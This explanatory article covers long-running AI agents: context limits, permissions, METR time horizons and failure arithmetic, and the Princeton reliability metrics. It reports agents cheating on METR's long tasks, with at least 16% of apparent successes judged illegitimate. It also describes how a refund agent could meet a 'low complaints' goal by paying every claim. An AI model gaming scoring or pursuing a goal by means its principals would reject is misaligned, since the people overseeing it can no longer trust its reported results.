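# AI agents in long-running real-world use: reliability failures and how they are governed

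## What long-running AI agents are and how their errors differ from a chatbot's

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions through software tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, and the same kind that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot answers and then waits for its user, while an agent can search a database, run a program, send an email or pay out money, receive the result and carry on. A long-running agent works this way for hours, days or months with little human input between steps. By late 2026 companies had put such agents in charge of shops, databases, long software projects and, in a few cases, human staff, so an agent's mistakes could make people lose money, data or working time.

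AI systems have only recently moved from answering questions to acting. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, people at the company had chatbots write short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025 and copied the output into text editors. By mid-2026, agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as one from consultation to delegation. In its study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, people mostly asked the agent to do a job, whereas chatbot users more often want advice or information. The two kinds of use overlap, however. In one week of June 2026, 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT involved at least one outside tool, and only 60.3% of those with Codex did.

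### How an agent works

Suppose a small firm sells kettles online. About fifteen customers a day ask for refunds, and the owner sets up an agent to handle the requests for a month.

The model produces only text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop to act in. When a customer writes that her kettle came with a cracked lid, the scaffold sends the model her email, the owner's refund policy and a list of the available tools. The model's reply includes a tool call, which is one action that an agent takes through software. The call is a short block of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as the order number 4417 for an order lookup. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text (one kettle, £38, twelve days since delivery) and sends everything back to the model. The next replies might call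 tools to check the courier's record, then refund the £38, then email the customer.

The agent repeatedly observes, chooses and acts in a loop that usually ends when the task is complete. Developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps, and the agent can also pause for a person at set checkpoints. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance. A workflow could handle most of the kettle firm's refunds, and more predictably than an agent. The reason to use an agent is to handle requests nobody scripted, such as one from a customer who paid half by gift card and has since moved house.

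Everything the model can take into account at one moment has to fit in its context window, which holds a limited amount of text. A month of refunds may not fit. Even before the window is full, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports, models gradually become less accurate at recalling particular items as the amount of text grows. A common remedy is to have the model summarise its work when the window is nearly full and start a new window from the summary. But the summary can omit a detail that matters later. Suppose the owner tells the agent on day three that one batch of kettles has faulty thermostats and that buyers may return those at any time. A week later, a summary keeps the firm's thirty-day rule but omits the exception. From then on, the agent refuses refunds to people who are entitled to them, and because it does so politely and cites the policy, its behaviour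 doesn't look like a malfunction.

Stored notes are the other common form of memory. The scaffold lets the agent write to a file outside the window and read it back later, so a note about the faulty batch would survive any number of summaries. But if the agent had written down the wrong batch number, that error would survive too, and the agent would apply it each time it read the file. Some scaffolds also split the work among several agents, each with its own window. Details can also get lost when these agents condense their results to report to a lead agent.

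Permissions determine which tool calls the scaffold will carry out. The kettle firm's owner might let the agent read all orders and pay refunds up to £100, and have the scaffold hold anything larger until she approves it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a stricter default that requires users to approve each action by hand, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A limit is more reliable as a permission than as an instruction, because the model would have to follow a written policy of "never refund more than £100" on every call, all month, whereas a payment account that rejects larger refunds enforces the limit whatever the model produces.

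### How long people leave agents alone

Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which required running several agents at once. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, because they know the tools unusually well and have no usage limits. The median user outside OpenAI ran Codex only occasionally during the day.

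An agent's running time does not show whether anyone was supervising it. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for evidence of unsupervised use in customer data from Ramp, a corporate card company. If agents worked around the clock without direction, business use of AI ought to spread more evenly over the week. Instead, Sunday's share of that use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. If the kettle firm's customers mostly wrote in on weekdays, its agent would have little to do on a Sunday with or without a supervisor. A survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site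 for programmers, also suggests that people still oversee agents. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reports that workplace use of agents rose sharply over a year, while most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

### Why errors cost more in long work

Chatbots also make mistakes. But if the owner asked one whether a customer qualified for a refund and it answered wrongly, she would read the answer before any money moved and might notice the error. Copying text from one program into another is tedious, but it gives a person a chance to catch mistakes before they take effect. Delegating the work to an agent removes that check from most steps, and letting the agent work for a month makes the problem worse in several ways.

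The most obvious difference is that an agent takes many more steps. An agent that handles fifteen requests a day, with roughly ten tool calls each, makes about 4,500 calls in a month, and any of them can go wrong. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, formerly an applied AI engineer at OpenAI, as saying that a system that is 95% accurate on single steps "becomes chaotic" over twenty of them. That is slightly too pessimistic if it means that every error ruins the task, because the agent gets a result back after each action and can use it to correct mistakes. If it looks up order 4471 by mistake and the database finds nothing, it can try 4417 next. Errors last when they return a believable result, such as when order 4471 exists but belongs to someone else.

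When an agent's error persists, later steps build on it. If the courier's record shows a parcel "returned to depot" and the agent logs it as returned to the firm, the stock count goes up by one. The web shop then sells a kettle that is not in stock. When the buyer complains, the agent correctly refunds her, but the sale should never have happened. Anthropic names such "compounding errors" as a risk of autonomy. A chatbot's user can start a new conversation, and little harm remains unless someone has acted on the bad answer, whereas the kettle firm's owner has to work out which of several thousand records were affected by the bad entry.

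Customers also learn how the agent behaves. For example, the agent may accept claims of a cracked lid without asking for a photograph, and one customer may mention this on a forum. In the third week the firm receives far more of these claims. Some are false, and others come from honest customers who would not have bothered if they had needed to take a photograph. The firm now pays repeatedly for a leniency that had cost it £38 once. The owner could not have caught this by testing the agent on last year's emails, because the customers who wrote them had not seen how the agent responds.

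Finally, some of an agent's actions have effects that are hard to undo. Willison's *Agents* cites the writer Chip Huyen's distinction between tools that only read, such as one that looks up an order, and tools that write, meaning that they change something. Some writes are easy to undo, such as tagging an order as "damaged". A refund to the wrong person is harder to undo. The owner can ask for her £38 back, but chasing it will soon cost more than that. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects at an acceptable cost.

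Irreversible actions are rare in most agents' work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. It used its own model to classify each call separately, and almost half the calls came from software engineering, where testing and review before release are comparatively easy. The refund agent's share would be far higher, because two of its ten calls per request, the payment and the email, are hard or impossible to reverse. That makes as many as 900 such calls in the month. The owner's setup partly determines which actions are irreversible. If the scaffold queues each day's refunds and pays them at five o'clock, they can all be cancelled until then. The firm can also restore a deleted customer record if it keeps a backup that the agent cannot reach.

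### Where the trouble comes from

When the agent wrongly pays a £38 refund, the accounts record the payment but not why it happened. The agent might have made an honest mistake, such as misreading a delivery date, while doing the job its owner gave it. Someone might have manipulated it, either with a false story or with text written to steer the model away from the owner's instructions. Or the agent might have pursued its goal by means the owner did not want. If she had told it to keep the number of open complaints low, it could do so by paying every claim immediately, since customers who get their money back tend to stop complaining. Her instructions allowed this, though she would have ruled it out if she had thought of it.

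Honest errors, lying customers and badly worded goals call for different repairs. An honest error often has a simple fix. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after moving to another folder, so the engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. That kind of fix doesn't protect an agent from a customer who lies. Stricter proof of purchase might, but it wouldn't correct a badly worded goal. A cap on payments limits the damage from all three problems without fixing any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, studying how agents behave under natural variation and incidental faults but leaving aside deliberate attacks and the alignment of a system's values with people's. The categories sometimes overlap in practice. An agent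 that accepts a clumsy fake receipt has been deceived by a customer, but it has also checked the receipt badly.

### Capability, reliability and the means of control

Capability is what an agent can do when it succeeds, and people usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Suppose two agents each settle 95 of 100 refunds correctly. One fails only on gift-card orders, and always fails on those, so the owner can handle them herself. The other fails on five unpredictable orders, sometimes refusing a customer £10 and sometimes wrongly paying out £400. Their averages are the same, but only the first could be left to handle the remaining orders unsupervised for a month. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one highly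 reliable within its limits. Their measurements, on several separate scales, suggest that reliability has improved more slowly than capability. Capability still matters, because an agent that cannot understand a courier's record will not handle returns reliably, however consistent it is.

A governance mechanism is any technical control, working procedure, company rule or law meant to keep an agent's behaviour within limits. Technical controls include the cap on payments and, more broadly, least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The refund agent, for example, does not need access to the payroll. Procedures cover what people do around the agent, such as trying it on ten orders a day before trusting it with all of them, or comparing its refunds with the bank statement every Friday. Human approval requires a person to approve chosen actions before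 the agent takes them, though an owner who approved all 150 calls a day would be doing her old job again. Monitoring lets people see what an agent is doing and step in, and public reporting on it has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things, one of which is oversight of agents on the company's own systems. Law, which applies from outside the firm, can determine what the firm owes a customer whom the agent has wrongly turned away, who bears the loss when a payment goes astray and, in some industries, whether an automated system may operate without a permit.

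## METR's task-length measurements and the arithmetic of long tasks

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR concentrates on 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate, but someone who lets an agent pay out money will want it to fail far less often. Estimating the horizon at 99% takes some arithmetic, and the result depends heavily on how agents fail.

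### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by timing people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 of METR's tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). Each task comes with a program that scores the result. METR hires professionals to attempt a task against the clock, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate.

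Agents then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent gets six independent runs at each task, and every run counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to the fitted value for that model, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. This figure is calculated from the same curve as the 50% horizon, not measured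 separately.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a person would take, and agents usually finish several times faster. A long job can also be a short task repeated many times. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, the kettle firm's month of refunds is mostly a task of a few minutes, which the agent does 450 times. It becomes a longer task where one request depends on another, such as when the agent has to remember for weeks that one batch of kettles has faulty thermostats.

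### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks that take them 15 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the task length for 50% success, called the 50% horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

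Horizons have since grown much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because it considered any result above 16 hours on the old suite unreliable.

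Task lengths at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that took its numbers from METR's data file in October 2026, lists the 80% figures for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the longest, at about 3.1 hours, compared with 17.4 hours at 50%. The other five models ranged from 49 to 90 minutes at 80%.

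The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

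### Multiplying small risks

Suppose a task has n steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing the task is p^n. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time.

The kettle firm's agent makes about ten tool calls per refund. If each call is right 99% of the time, one refund in ten contains an error. At 99.9%, one refund in a hundred does. Even at that rate, the owner should expect four or five errors over the month's 4,500 calls, and the chance of a month without any is about 1%.

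Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, avoided that problem by measuring the work in time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, meaning the chance that it makes a task-ending error in the next unit of work, given that it has not yet failed. A radioactive atom behaves the same way. However long it has lasted, its chance of decaying in the next minute is unchanged, so a lump of the material halves in a fixed time. An agent with a constant hazard rate has a half-life too, and this is simply its 50% horizon:

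P(success) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

Tp = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50%, this gives about 8.7 hours at 80%, 23 minutes at 99% and 2.3 minutes at 99.9%. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. So an agent with an even chance of completing a job of more than three working days could be trusted only with jobs of less than half an hour if the acceptable failure rate is one in a hundred.

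### Where the constant rate fails

If the hazard rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be a little under a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's data, the 80% horizon is shorter than that for all six models that Metavert lists.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard rate were constant | 80% horizon in METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours |
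| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

For most of these models, the miss could be due to chance, because the margins of error are wide. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, for instance, could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. But six misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, even allowing for all six models having attempted the same tasks. If the ratios in the table also hold for a model with a 27-hour horizon, its 80% horizon is between 2.6 and 6.3 hours, rather than 8.7.

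Part of the gap may come from how METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these few failures make the whole curve shallower. In its March note, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. With a 50% horizon of 9 hours, a constant hazard rate would predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, which isn't far from the adjusted figure. Still, the easy failures did happen, and the kettle firm's owner should worry about an agent that can do a day's programming but occasionally fails a five-minute job.

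Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. It has an extra parameter, k, that describes how the hazard rate changes over a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

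The horizon formula needs only a small change:

Tp = T50 × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

With k at 0.6, the Weibull curve converts a 27-hour horizon at 50% success to 4.1 hours at 80%, which is in line with METR's data. At 99%, the horizon is 1.4 minutes, compared with 23 minutes under a constant failure rate. At 99.9%, it is under two seconds, which is shorter than any real job, so the curve should not be extrapolated that far. For tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve predicts a higher chance of success than a constant failure rate does, such as 35% instead of 25% for a 54-hour task.

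METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. We can't tell from the data which curve is right. The arithmetic therefore shows that the horizon for high success rates is far shorter than 27 hours, but not whether it is minutes or seconds.

An agent's average hazard rate can fall over time even if no task gets safer as it goes on, because hard tasks tend to fail early and leave the easy ones running. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. About 25% of all the tasks fail in the first hour. By the eleventh hour, nearly all the hard tasks have already failed, so the failure rate among those still running is below 1%. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and METR's results suggest that tasks do differ this much. OpenAI's GPT-5 had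 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

The kettle firm's owner can plan around tasks that always fail, such as the gift-card orders. The chain formula, which assumes every step has the same independent risk of failure, fits only tasks that the same agent completes on some runs and fails on others.

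### Repairing errors and repeating them

The chain formula also doesn't account for agents fixing their own errors. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but fixes nine in ten of these errors before they do any harm. Its rate of lasting errors is then 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it fixes only half of them, the chance is 61%. If e is the error rate and r is the share of errors that the agent fixes, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

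Ord's original model fit the data well, which he took as a hint that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. Agents have probably improved at this since then. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

METR's horizons already include this kind of repair because METR scores only the final result, so adding a bonus for recovery to the 27-hour figure would count it twice. A separate check could still help. If a second program caught nine in ten of the remaining failures and the agent could then fix them, a constant-rate horizon of 23 minutes at a 99% success rate would grow to almost four hours.

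But an agent can repair a mistake only before the action is final. An agent writing code for METR can test and fix it repeatedly before submitting it, whereas once the refund agent pays the wrong customer, the money has gone. The same model will therefore repair a smaller share of its errors in refund work than in programming, so a time horizon measured on coding tasks probably overstates the length of refund jobs it can complete.

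Errors can also make further errors more likely, because a model's earlier output stays in its context window for a while and influences what it writes next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and facts needed for a long task, so that they only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes when the window contained their earlier ones. Larger models were no better in this respect, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not show the effect. The experiments used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how strong the effect is in late-2026 agents.

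Suppose an agent's error rate is 1% per step until its first uncorrected error and 3% afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, because the chain formula covers only the time up to the first error, but the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 1.7. The extra errors make little difference if one bug is enough to fail the task, but they matter a good deal in the kettle firm, where each error may affect a different customer. Starting a new context window can clear out the old mistakes, provided the summary doesn't carry them over.

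### Will better models solve the problem?

There is some reason to expect that reliability will improve without separate effort if horizons keep growing at their present pace. Under the chain formula, an agent that is right 99% of the time per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step therefore lets the agent complete a task ten times as long with the same odds of success.

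The horizons at high success rates seem to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. In the March 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects the same at even higher success rates, although it hasn't measured them. If the 99% horizon is 23 minutes now and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 27 hours in about 22 months. If it is actually 1.4 minutes now, reaching 27 hours will take about three years.

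This argument holds for jobs that stay the same. A refund that takes a person five minutes today will still take five minutes next year, and a better agent will get more refunds right.

But people give agents longer jobs as the agents improve. Programmers who once copied short pieces of code out of a chatbot now leave agents to work for hours. Someone who always assigns tasks at the 80% horizon will see one in five fail, however good the agents become, because the tasks grow as fast as the horizon does. Each failure also wastes more time, because a person has to redo a three-hour job rather than a ten-minute one.

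METR (2026) wrote in a January note on the limits of time horizons that an agent with twice the time horizon may need a person to step in half as often. But the agent will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

More volume can also cancel the gains in reliability. If the kettle firm's agent gets 1% of 450 monthly refunds wrong, four or five customers a month suffer. If a new agent is ten times as reliable but the owner gives it ten times as many requests, the same number suffer. She may think that worthwhile, since the firm gets far more work done. But she could instead keep the agent on refunds alone and have a tenth as many mistakes.

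### Clean tasks and messy work

METR can't confidently estimate agents' 99% time horizon, the length of task they complete 99% of the time. According to its January note, measuring this would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, but the whole suite had only 228 up to May 2026. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length, and its measured horizon would be zero.

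Horizons at high success rates depend on short tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length has little to do with how difficult it is for agents. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 99% horizon of 23 minutes would also be hard to tell apart from one of 5 minutes, since agents succeed about equally often at both lengths.

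METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. The 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

Most real work is also unlike METR's tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and easy for a program to score. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program. Horizons vary between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes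 at making coffee in the real world.

METR's November update included some work that is harder to score. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models are improving at this work, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline above METR's bar, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

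Companies that develop the models see a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of the same models' horizons on METR's tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR estimates from a general index of AI capability, so some of the gap may be extrapolation error. Even so, the gap is about as large as the differences METR found between kinds of work. A 33-fold gap would reduce a four-hour horizon to about seven minutes.

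METR's January note also reports that none of the tasks required an agent to exchange messages with a person while it worked. This omission matters a good deal to a shop, because the refund agent has to exchange messages with customers on almost every request, and some customers leave out the order number, change their story or get angry.

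## The Princeton study of agent reliability

Unlike METR, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents on customer service and research questions, and measured how the agents failed as well as how often. They ran every task several times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. The final version of the study, in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

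### Four concerns from safety engineering

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents. Nobody can list everything customers might write to the kettle firm, and its software and policies keep changing. Failure can also be hard to define, since an agent might refund the right person without checking who she is. The researchers therefore identified four concerns that recur in the standards for aircraft, nuclear power stations, cars and industrial plants.

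Consistency means an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means it keeps working when conditions change, such as when a tool fails or a customer words a request oddly. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. Safety, which the researchers define narrowly, means its failures do limited harm. American aviation rules, for example, set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but allow more frequent minor failures.

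### Repeating the same task

The main consistency score depends on how often an agent succeeds when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for that task is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds at a task in four out of five runs has a p of 0.8, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. Five successes score 1, and three score 0.04. The agent's outcome consistency is its average score over all tasks. In the preprint, a mistake in the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Four readers pointed this out, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's data. The final version uses the corrected formula.

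Failing a task in all five runs also scores 1, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from success. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest therefore scores 1. So would a refund agent that always failed on gift-card orders and never on others. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each task scores about 0.04 over many runs.

An agent's success rate also depends on whether it has to succeed once in several tries or every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run has a 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, which developers call pass@5, but only a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of succeeding all five times, called pass^5. A programmer who can run the agent five times and keep whichever version passes the tests cares about pass@5. The kettle firm needs a high pass^5 because its agent gets one try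 per customer, and if five people report the same cracked lid, all five should get their money back. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study by the AI training data supplier Toloka, tested 18 models on routine office tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded five times out of five on 52% of the tasks.

The Princeton researchers also compared the steps that agents took, but only in successful runs, according to Princeton University's *Methodology* page. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, checks the courier's record, pays the refund and sends an email. On a second run, it pays before checking the courier's record. Both runs use each of the four tools equally often, so they score 1 for their mix of actions. To score the order of actions, the researchers divided the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of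 the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from 1. Here, two edits are needed, so the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A separate score for resources falls as cost, running time and the number of calls vary more between runs. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, steps and resources.

### Changed conditions, confidence and harm

The researchers measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when customers reword their requests scores 0.9.

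Predictability depends on two qualities, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, the researchers sort runs into ten bands by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band. The calibration score is 1 minus the weighted average of these gaps. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings score 0.5. If the refund agent reports 80% confidence every time and gets 80% of refunds right, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help the owner choose which refunds to check.

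The overall predictability score, called a Brier score, combines the two:

1 − the average of (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 80% gets 0.84, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can flag its own mistakes.

To calculate the safety score, the researchers multiply the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. They report safety separately and average the other three scores into one figure for reliability, because including safety in the average could hide a rare disaster.

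### Research questions and airline customers

GAIA, one of the study's two benchmarks, consists of questions with short, checkable answers. People get over 90% of them right, but answering one can take many steps, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and running code. The researchers used 165 of the questions.

The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. *Benchmarking AI agents*, by Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, describes a realistic database with tools, a policy document that the agent must follow, and a language model that plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, with the right flight changed and the right sum refunded. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, some answer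 keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel.

Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, but results still varied, partly because small rounding differences on busy servers can change what a model writes next. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite each instruction in five ways, adding the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences found in real messages. In another test, they injected faults, mostly timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls. In a third, they renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

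### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google has scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026.

| Score | GAIA, 2.5 Pro | GAIA, 3.1 Pro | τ-bench, 2.5 Pro | τ-bench, 3.1 Pro |
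|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 82.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The raw numbers somewhat exaggerate the lag. On GAIA, the 15 models' reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.85, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, so a rise of 0.04 covers a quarter of the range, compared with a little over a third for the rise in accuracy. The overall score also penalises a model for reaching the right answer by different routes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro varied its steps more than its predecessor did. If consistency were measured by outcomes alone, the newer model's reliability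 on GAIA would be 0.85 instead of 0.82, while the older one's would stay at 0.78. A fixed sequence of steps helps an auditor, but the order doesn't matter to a customer who gets the right refund.

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is a clearer case of low consistency. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. Its outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.60. A model would get that score if, for example, all five runs agreed on three of every eight tasks and one run differed from the other four on the rest.

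The least accurate model on GAIA succeeded in 13% of runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 79%, but both had an outcome consistency of 0.84, because the measure counts repeated failure as consistent too. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models' runs vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. But some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time.

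### Broken tools and untidy messages

Fourteen of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA when the test made 20% of tool calls fail. In the procedure that Rabanser and colleagues describe, however, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore has to deal with only about one fault in ten, or 2% of all calls. The result shows that agents cope with occasional breakdowns, but not that they could cope with a long outage, such as a website being down all afternoon.

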